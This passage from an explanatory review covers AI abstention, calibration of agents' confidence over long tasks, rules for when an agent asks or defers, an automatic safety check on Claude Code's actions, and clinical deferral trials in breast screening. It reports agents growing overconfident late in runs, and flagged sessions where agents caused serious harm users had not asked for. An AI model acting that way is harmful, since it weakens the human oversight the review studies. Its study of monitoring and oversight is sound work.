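which is above zero exactly when c is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) With a target of 75%, guessing on the 100 questions would now lose 180 points on average, so the best policy is to abstain. This is Chow's rule with the cost of a rejection set at 1 − t.

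Stating the target also makes the behaviour easy to check. A tester can ask the same questions with several targets and see whether the model answers fewer, and gets fewer wrong, as the target rises. The scheme still penalises all wrong answers equally. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the application and the user.

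A developer can also directly train a model to abstain. Allahyar and colleagues taught GLiDE to choose "I don't know" based on its own confidence rather than that of its teacher models. If the choice were based on the teachers' confidence, GLiDE might learn to answer questions that only they could answer.

Greater ability alone does not seem to solve the problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions, including many questions with no definite answer because they rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training covers. All 20 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

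### Why good steps do not guarantee a good run

Suppose the clinic uses an agent to arrange follow-up appointments. Each appointment takes 20 steps, such as finding the patient's record and checking a doctor's calendar, and a failure at any step ruins the appointment. If each step has a 98% chance of success and failures are independent, the whole run has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of success, but this can be very different if failures are linked.

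| How failures are linked | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No run ever has more than one failure | 60% |
| Independent | 67% |
| In 1% of runs every step fails, otherwise independent | 81% |
| All failures fall in the same 2% of runs | 98% |

A stated confidence of 98% at each step is perfectly calibrated in every row. Checking the steps one at a time therefore cannot tell the clinic whether two in five appointments will go wrong or one in fifty. The exact formula, which Lin and colleagues take from the chain rule of probability, is

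chance of success = (1 − λ₁) · (1 − λ₂) · … · (1 − λ_T),

where T is the number of steps and λₜ is the chance that step t fails given that every earlier step succeeded. The usual shortcut replaces λₜ with the step's overall failure rate, which is correct only when earlier successes make no difference to it.

Small errors in the step probabilities also build up. If the true success rate is 96% instead of 98%, the chance of 20 independent successes is 44%, not 67%. Lin and colleagues measured this effect on chains of four unrelated questions. When they multiplied the stated confidences, calibration errors of 16 to 20 percentage points for single answers grew to 36 to 53 points. In the one set-up where failures were measurably linked, overconfidence in the single answers had about ten times the effect of the links.

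Many agents can also detect a failed step and try again, so multiplying step probabilities does not give their chance of completing the task. The developer needs a forecast for the whole run.

### Overconfidence that appears late

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can supply that forecast themselves. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. Two models looked up articles to answer the same 300 questions, with at most six steps per question. Two other models carried out simulated household tasks, with at most 50 steps per task. For comparison, a simple formula predicted success using only the number of steps taken so far.

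The gap in the table is the average stated chance of success minus the share of runs that succeeded, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence. The ranking columns show how often a forecast from a successful run was higher than one from a failed run, which would happen 50% of the time with random forecasts.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Early gap | Late gap | Ranking by stated confidence | Ranking by step count |
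|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −10 | +29 | 59% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +25 | +61 | better than step count | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −12 | +42 | 53% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30 | +83 | 29% | 77% |

Stated confidence predicted success clearly better than the step count did for Gemini, but clearly worse in both household experiments. For the larger Qwen model, the difference was too small to be sure of. The step count was informative in the household tasks because successful runs finished early, while failing ones tended to continue until they reached the limit. Llama's confidence was misleading because it was usually higher in runs that failed.

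All four models were overconfident late in a run, when a supervisor has the least time left to step in. An overall average can hide this. For Qwen2.5-32B, the calibration error across all steps was 12.5 points, which combined underconfidence at the start with overconfidence at the end. Isotonic regression fitted to all steps together cut the error to 2.8 points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Developers should therefore measure calibration error separately for early and late steps, and record whether the model was overconfident or underconfident in each.

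A model's confidence in its individual actions can't replace a forecast for the whole task. Late in the household runs, the models' confidence in their next action was too low, but their forecast of completing the task was much too high.

Errors also clustered in some of the household runs, as in the lower rows of the table for the clinic's agent. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives an expected 49% of runs with no wrong step, but the actual share was 62%.

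The 50-step runs involved only two small models, and Gemini, the strongest of the four, did only the short task. Its late gap was calculated from only 13 forecasts. The study is therefore good evidence that developers need to check confidence late in a run, but it doesn't reliably show how overconfident the best current agents are on long tasks.

### Raising doubt before the action

In the household runs that contained an error, Qwen made its first mistake about 35% of the way through and Llama about 20%. The agents' average confidence in the mistaken action was still about 85%. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake. Yet no more than one in ten went on to complete the task, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps used for repairs.

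Some actions cannot be undone. Suppose the clinic's agent has a 10% chance of being wrong, asking the staff incurs a loss of 2, and their answer always resolves the uncertainty.

| Situation | Harm if wrong | Expected harm avoided by asking | Net value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to open a file that may be the wrong one | 1 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| About to send a letter saying a patient is healthy | 100 | 10 | +8 |
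| Letter sent, and too late to prevent the harm | 100 | 0 | −2 |

The chance of error is the same in each row, but asking is worthwhile only before the letter goes out. Lin and colleagues therefore argue for judging an interruption by its intervention advantage:

advantage = E[utility if someone intervenes now] − E[utility if the agent continues].

A threshold on the chance of failure gives the same decisions as a threshold on the benefit of stepping in only if that benefit rises with the chance of failure. This is true for a single prediction with fixed losses, as in Chow's rule. It may not be true during a long task, because the chance of failure may be highest when nothing can be done about it. Waiting a few steps may bring useful evidence, but a rough warning before a letter is sent is more useful than a well-calibrated one afterwards.

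### Asking a question and handing over

An agent that is unsure can ask a clarifying question and use the answer to continue the task, or it can defer and hand the decision to a human. Asking is better when the agent is unsure what the person wants. Suppose a receptionist tells the agent to cancel a patient's appointment, and the patient has two. The agent should ask which one the receptionist meant, because it can't find that in the records. If the agent is instead unsure whether the patient can safely wait another month, the receptionist may not know either, and the agent should pass the decision to a doctor.

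Choosing a good question is itself a calculation. Lin and colleagues describe a rule that picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(intent) − average of H(intent | answer),

where H is entropy, here a measure of uncertainty about what the user wants. If both appointments are equally likely, asking which one to cancel gains 1 bit. Asking for the patient's phone number gains nothing, even if the agent has no idea what the number is. The agent should ask only when the gain is worth the interruption.

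Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Cosmic, a software company, reports from the same study that the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

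The agent kept the task in most of these stops. When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to obtain a password or other access in 12%. Only 11% of stops were requests for approval before an action. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories.

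Asking more often on harder tasks is a good sign, but it does not show that the agent asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect the numbers. A stronger test would compare error rates at points where the agent asked with those at similar points where it went ahead without asking.

### Approval by severity

A rule based on confidence stops the agent when it is unsure, while a rule based on severity stops it when a mistake would do great harm, however sure it is. Suppose an agent is 99% confident that it should delete a table of patient records and 60% confident about the name of a draft file. With a 95% confidence threshold, it deletes the records without asking but asks about the file name. With a severity rule, it asks before deleting the records and names the file itself.

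Severity rules resemble minimax because they ignore probability, so they can cause unnecessary interruptions. These are few if severe actions are rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, so a rule covering just those would cause about 8 interruptions per 1,000 actions. With reliable probabilities, the clinic could do better by asking whenever the chance of error times the harm exceeds the burden of asking. But the type of action is usually known in advance, while an agent's confidence can be badly wrong. Lin and colleagues argue similarly for withholding whole classes of irreversible operations from an agent, which can limit the worst harm even when its confidence is inaccurate.

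By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the replacement, which the company introduced in August for most individual and team subscribers. An automatic check examines each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

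Anthropic made the change partly because users approved 97% of the requests, probably often without reading them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each unnecessary question may therefore make the next answer less reliable. A fixed penalty per review does not account for this effect.

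The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check, but users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the experiment, the automatic check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

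Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for a whole task, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests that they read the plans, though it does not prove that they judge them well. For a long task, asking the user to approve the plan, and again before any irreversible step, may protect them better than asking them to approve fifty routine commands.

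## Evidence from medical screening and from the people who review

Most of the experiments so far simulated the reviewer or assumed that the reviewer's accuracy was fixed. Breast screening has better evidence, including a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women and practising radiologists. However, the trial's design resembles deferral but is not the same, so its results may not apply.

### Routing by risk and routing by uncertainty

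In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. A model can reduce this work in two ways. With risk routing, one radiologist still reads every image, and a second reads only those the model rates most likely to show cancer. With uncertainty routing, which is deferral in the strict sense, the model decides the cases where its confidence is high, and radiologists read only the rest.

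Four of the ten patients in the running example show the difference. In this table, risk routing adds a second reader when the probability of disease is above 30%, and uncertainty routing defers cases when confidence is below 75%.

| Patient | Probability of disease | Risk routing | Uncertainty routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | one reader | model clears |
| 8 | 40% | two readers | reviewer decides |
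| 9 | 70% | two readers | reviewer decides |
| 10 | 90% | two readers | model recalls |

Patient 10 gets the most human attention under risk routing and none under uncertainty routing.

In a real screening programme, the two designs select mostly the same images, because cancer is rare. A calibrated model would rarely give a probability above 50%, so the images with the highest risk are usually also the ones with the most uncertain predictions. The designs differ mainly in what happens to the other images. A radiologist still looks at them under risk routing, but nobody does under deferral. A successful trial of risk routing therefore does not show that a model can safely clear patients by itself.

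### Sweden's MASAI trial

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer…*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report on MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. The trial covered 105,934 women who attended screening at four sites in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. A computer randomly assigned half to standard double reading and half to AI-supported reading, in which a commercial model called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

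| Risk score | Readers | What the radiologists saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | the score |
| 8–9 | one | the score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | two | the score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| highest 1% | two | the same, with an instruction to recall unless the finding was obviously a false alarm |

The supplier set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start and turned on the marks after their own first look. They made every final decision and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

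| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI support reduced the number of readings by 44% and raised the cancer detection rate by 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%). The number of false alarms hardly changed.

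Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. They were the trial's main outcome because they come closest to measuring the harm from a wrong "clear". *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI support to the rate with standard reading was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that test. The trial therefore provides good evidence against a large rise in interval cancers, but does not establish a fall.

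Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts as 338 of 420 cancers and 262 of 355. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 may have been tumours that a later screening round would have found, or that would never have caused trouble. Finding such tumours raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. With the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78%.

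Later screening rounds will help show whether the earlier diagnoses benefit patients. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and diagnoses of the lowest-grade non-invasive tumours, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

The trial also changed several things at once. A radiologist in the AI group saw a score and sometimes marks, and was usually the only reader. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to influence the readers, so that they would raise fewer false alarms in low-risk images and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones. The result applies to these changes together, so it does not show that a programme could drop the second reader and leave out the marks.

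#### Could the model have decided alone?

Some of the trial's figures are relevant to real deferral. According to Springer Medicine's report on the first 80,000 women, the AI group needed 5,000 readings per cancer found for scores of 1–7 and 212 for scores of 8–9. In the full trial, standard double reading needed 419. The low-risk images therefore took about 12 times as many readings per cancer as standard double reading, and a rule based on expected loss might well leave them to the model. But these figures count only the cancers that a radiologist found. A radiologist who saw a low score may also have looked less carefully, which would make the low-risk images seem safer than they were.

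The case for letting the model recall women without a radiologist is much weaker. Despite the instruction, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group (655 examinations). Recalling all of them automatically would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that took place. Among the first 80,000 women, this group contained more than half of the cancers found with AI support, but only 28% of its examinations led to a cancer diagnosis.

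Two retrospective studies indicate how many cancers automatic clearing might miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1. Of the cancers detected at screening, 87.1% had a score of 10 with the older version and 93.5% with the newer one. If the model had cleared every image with a lower score, the programme would have missed 12.9% of those cancers with the older version and 6.5% with the newer one. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations that used a different model and a three-dimensional form of mammography. The study estimated that triage could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

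### The UK's EDITH trial

A larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), is under way in the UK. It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports a budget of £10 million and a size of nearly 700,000 women over three years. The University of Warwick's *EDITH* page gives a planned total of 660,000 women from 30 screening centres.

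The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme*, lists three arms: AI replaces the second reader, AI performs triage, or two readers continue as they do now. The researchers will compare costs and clinical results. They will also check whether accuracy varies between AI suppliers, which MASAI could not do because it used a single product.

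Zhang (2026), in Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that at least one radiologist will read every image during the trial, so EDITH will not test a model that clears women by itself. It could still answer some questions that MASAI left open. If the three arms are equal in size, each will have about four times as many women as a MASAI group, which would roughly halve the uncertainty about interval cancers. Randomising clusters instead of individual women will reduce that gain.

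In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### CoDoC, an early test of deferral proper

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested CoDoC, a system in which a diagnostic model decides some cases alone. CoDoC leaves the existing model unchanged and uses only its score for each image. A small additional model learns which scores mean that a case should go to a clinician.

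CoDoC estimates the optimal deferral rule from past cases with a known diagnosis, the model's score and the clinician's decision. Suppose the model would clear a patient. Deferring changes the result only if the clinician would recall that patient, which is good if the patient has the disease and bad otherwise. The advantage of deferring at score z is therefore

λ · P(z and clinician recalls | disease) − (1 − λ) · P(z and clinician recalls | healthy),

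where λ is the weight on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the system clears. If the model would recall the patient, deferring matters only when the clinician would clear them, and the advantage is

(1 − λ) · P(z and clinician clears | healthy) − λ · P(z and clinician clears | disease).

If 1% of patients have the disease, the costs in the screening example correspond to a λ of about 0.17. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive, but its objective includes no cost for a review, so a clinic that pays for reviews would need an advantage somewhat above zero before deferring.

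Only 243 women in the data used to fit the rule had cancer, so many different thresholds fit equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimated probabilities across neighbouring scores and sets the amount of smoothing using a separate set of cases.

#### What the records showed

The main test used the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
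|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

CoDoC reduced clinical workload by 66% compared with having two readers review every image. Dvijotham and colleagues also report 25% fewer false alarms at an equivalent detection rate, though the reduction calculated from the specificities in the table is about 20%.

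The version set for sensitivity would have found about 14 more cancers than two readers, but raised about 250 more false alarms, or about 18 per additional cancer. In the screening example, 20 needless recalls are as bad as one missed disease, so this version would be a small improvement even before counting the saved readings.

Dvijotham and colleagues describe the version with a single reader as more accurate than two readers, with only 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity was higher, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, which means it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The paper's main comparisons used a margin of 5 points for calling a system no worse. A 5-point drop in this group would mean about 21 more missed cancers, so a clinic should look at the number of patients affected as well as whether a system was judged no worse.

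CoDoC also did well on two American mammogram datasets. On one, it matched the clinicians' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. But that test set had only about 30 cancers, so detecting or missing a single cancer changes sensitivity by about 3 points.

The tuberculosis results are less favourable. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC improved specificity for three of five commercial models. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule using the model's confidence score could have improved results significantly. A clinician may be right where the model is wrong, but deferring to the clinician improves results only if the score helps to identify those cases.

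All these tests were retrospective. The clinicians had made their decisions years earlier, while reading ordinary mixtures of images, and none knew that a model had deferred a case. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as "hypothetical".

### What has followed

Google has since tested a mammography model in British screening services. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first evaluated the model on 115,973 past mammograms from five services. The model's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, but its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the model increased cancer detection by 17.7% and reduced reading time by 32%.

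The researchers then ran the model at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the retrospective data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold, so a clinic that copied the original threshold would have started with the wrong one.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* applied CoDoC's idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at recognising early scarring. On the test sets, a system that chose between them reduced the number of cases needing a radiologist by 74–92%. Deferral is promising here because the relative strengths of the radiologists and the model depend on something recognisable, the stage of scarring.

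Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *DEGRE*, focused on the rejector, training a small network to predict when an ensemble would be wrong. Across 12 medical image datasets, this reduced the area under the risk-acceptance curve by an average of 68% compared with a standard confidence threshold.

That gain needs confirmation. The network's two inputs are the ensemble's confidence and a measure that the paper calls disagreement. But the paper computes disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction, which for a yes-or-no question contains the same information as the confidence, so it is unclear why the method does so much better on those questions. Some test sets were also tiny. The percentages for one collection of head scans imply 30 images, of which the new rule accepted 28 and the standard rule 25, with two errors each.

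#### Chest X-rays with a separate decision for each finding

A chest X-ray can show several conditions, and a model may be sure about one and unsure about another. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, summarises a study in *Scientific Reports* in which the model decides separately for each finding whether to abstain. It calculates the entropy of each finding's probability and passes the finding to a radiologist if the entropy is above a threshold.

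When the model kept 70% of its predictions on one large public collection, balanced accuracy rose by 7 to 9 percentage points for all four conditions tested, and balanced error fell by 25–36%. These figures imply that the balanced error on the predictions it kept was still around a fifth, which is high for a system that would decide alone. The researchers also found improvements when they trained models on one hospital collection and tested them on others.

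Deferring 30% of findings can send far more than 30% of X-rays to a radiologist. If the model defers each of four findings independently 30% of the time, 76% of X-rays will have at least one deferred finding. The share falls to 30% only if the model defers all four findings on the same X-rays. Once a radiologist has opened an X-ray, checking the other findings may take little extra time.

Like the confidence-aware rule for retinal images, ranking patients by entropy gives low priority to those whose predicted risk is far from 50%, even when a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm.

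The studies differ greatly in how close they came to real patients.

| Study | Who gets human attention | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | everyone, and more for high risk | randomised trial, in which routing affected care |
| EDITH | everyone, with AI as second reader or for triage | randomised trial, no results yet |
| Google's model in British services | everyone, in the simulated second-reader design | old records, then a live run that did not affect care |
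| CoDoC | only deferred patients | old records |
| Liver scarring | only deferred patients | test sets |
| Chest X-rays | only deferred findings | public image collections |

No patient's care depended on any of the deferral systems in this table. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials, but those trials tested AI as assistance.

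### How a deferral message changes the reviewer's answer

A retrospective test assumes that people would have given the same answers if a model had sent them the case. Bondi and colleagues checked this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to decide whether a photograph contained an animal, which could be camouflaged, distant or partly out of view.

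The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photographs that a model had deferred, chosen so that the model was right about exactly half. Participants saw no message for 20 of the photographs. For the others, they saw that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, or both.

| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
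| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages the paper reports. Telling people only that the model had deferred gave the best result. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a hard photograph and concentrated more, but they did not measure how long people looked at each photograph.

Showing the prediction did harm because it influenced people most when it was wrong. On photographs that the model had misclassified, seeing only its prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, to 41.9%, which is worse than chance. On photographs it had classified correctly, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points, because people already tended to agree with the model when it was right. People also followed the prediction more often when they were unsure of their own answer.

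Whether showing the prediction raises accuracy depends on how often the model is right about deferred cases. If the two effects stayed the same size, it would do so when the model was right about more than 63% of them, since 0.63 × 5.1 ≈ 0.37 × 8.7. A model that defers every case below 75% confidence could be right more or less often than that, so the clinic should test both versions of the message with its own reviewers.

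Bondi and colleagues warn that the result may not transfer to other tasks or to specialists. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the messages affected them somewhat differently from the other participants. The session took 20 to 30 minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether telling people "this one is hard" still has an effect after a month.

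### Automation bias and tired reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Serengeti experiment shows a mild form, in which predictions changed about 8% of answers. A recent mammography system is designed to reduce the problem by flagging when radiologists should ignore the model.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* (Hall, 2026) describes an AI system for reading screening mammograms that Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented at a radiology conference. The system puts each image in one of three zones. The model's positive predictions are reliable in the first zone, and its negative predictions are reliable in the second. In the third, radiologists are advised to rely on their own assessment. Average sensitivity was 95% with the three-zone system, 73.3% with ordinary AI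 scores and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly.

Bahl acknowledges that these figures need to be confirmed in a larger study. Without AI, only 66.4% of the images that readers called negative were free of cancer, so about half of the test images probably showed cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in British screening. Readers in such a test expect to find cancer often, so the same advice could affect them differently in routine screening. The system also only assists the radiologist, who still decides every case.

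MASAI provides some reassurance that experienced readers do not simply follow the model. They declined to recall most of the women with the model's highest risk scores, although their instructions favoured recall. It is harder to detect when a reader sees a low score and stops looking too soon, but that mistake would tend to raise the number of interval cancers, and there was no sign of an overall rise in the trial. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience, and less experienced readers might rely on the model more.

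People can also become less careful as they work. In Anthropic's experiment with its programming agent, testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands after approving many harmless ones. A deferral queue strains reviewers differently, because it removes the easy cases and leaves them with difficult ones all day. The medical studies in this section did not measure accuracy over such a shift.

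The number of cases is a poor measure of that workload. Suppose a radiologist spends 30 seconds on each of 900 easy images and three minutes on each of 100 hard ones. The easy images take 7.5 hours and the hard ones take 5. Passing the easy images to a model removes 90% of the images but only 60% of the work, and the radiologist spends the remaining five hours entirely on hard images. Google's simulation showed a similar gap, with the replacement of one of two readers saving 32% of reading time rather than half.

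### Why accuracy measured beforehand may not last

Reviewers will probably do worse on deferred patients than on ordinary ones. In the Serengeti project, individual volunteers had been right about 96.1% of past photographs, but participants who were shown no message were right about only 58.4% of the deferred ones. Not all of that drop comes from difficulty, because the participants were different people and the researchers had deliberately included many photographs that the model got wrong. But a deferral rule based on 96% accuracy would have overestimated how well the participants did on deferred photographs.

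Reviewers may also change how readily they recall a patient. Suppose a radiologist's suspicion of healthy patients follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while for patients with cancer the mean is 2.5. The radiologist recalls everyone above a cut-off. The table shows the errors for two cut-offs in groups of 1,000 patients.

| Cut-off | Missed, of 5 cancers | False alarms, of 995 healthy | Missed, of 200 cancers | False alarms, of 800 healthy |
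|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 23 | 62 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 66 | 32 | 53 |

The radiologist is equally skilled in both rows. Among the ordinary patients, lowering the cut-off prevents less than one missed cancer and adds 43 or 44 false alarms. In the high-risk group, it prevents 30 missed cancers and adds 35 false alarms. A sensible radiologist would therefore use a lower cut-off for the high-risk group, and MASAI's designers showed the scores partly to encourage this. A clinic that measured the radiologist's error rates on ordinary patients would then overestimate the miss rate for deferred patients and underestimate the false-alarm rate.

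Accuracy can also improve with practice. In MASAI's first 80,000 women, AI support raised the detection rate from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio for the whole trial was 1.29, which implies a ratio of about 1.6 among the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the system and come to trust it more. With only about 150 cancers in that group, chance could also explain much of the difference.

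A software update can change which cases reach the reviewer even if the written rule, such as "two readers for a score of 10", stays the same. Transpara's newer version gave a score of 10 to more of the cancers found at screening, but not to more of the interval cancers. The clinic therefore needs to measure reviewers again whenever the model, the threshold or the message changes. It could do this by mixing some cases with known answers into the queue, alongside its random audits of the cases the model accepts.

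### Legal duties of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

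Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, and to medical devices and other regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. A hospital should therefore check the latest consolidated text before planning around any of these dates.

Article 14 requires oversight that fits the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a person to read every case. When a model defers only some cases, reviewers cannot reverse the decisions they are never shown. A clinic could audit the cases the model decides alone, let staff reopen any of them, and give someone the power to send every case to a person. Whether these measures would satisfy Article 14 for a model that clears patients alone is open to interpretation.

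In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles include focusing on the performance of the human and the AI as a team, and monitoring after deployment. For a deferral system, focusing on team performance means testing reviewers on the cases the model would send them, with the message they would see.
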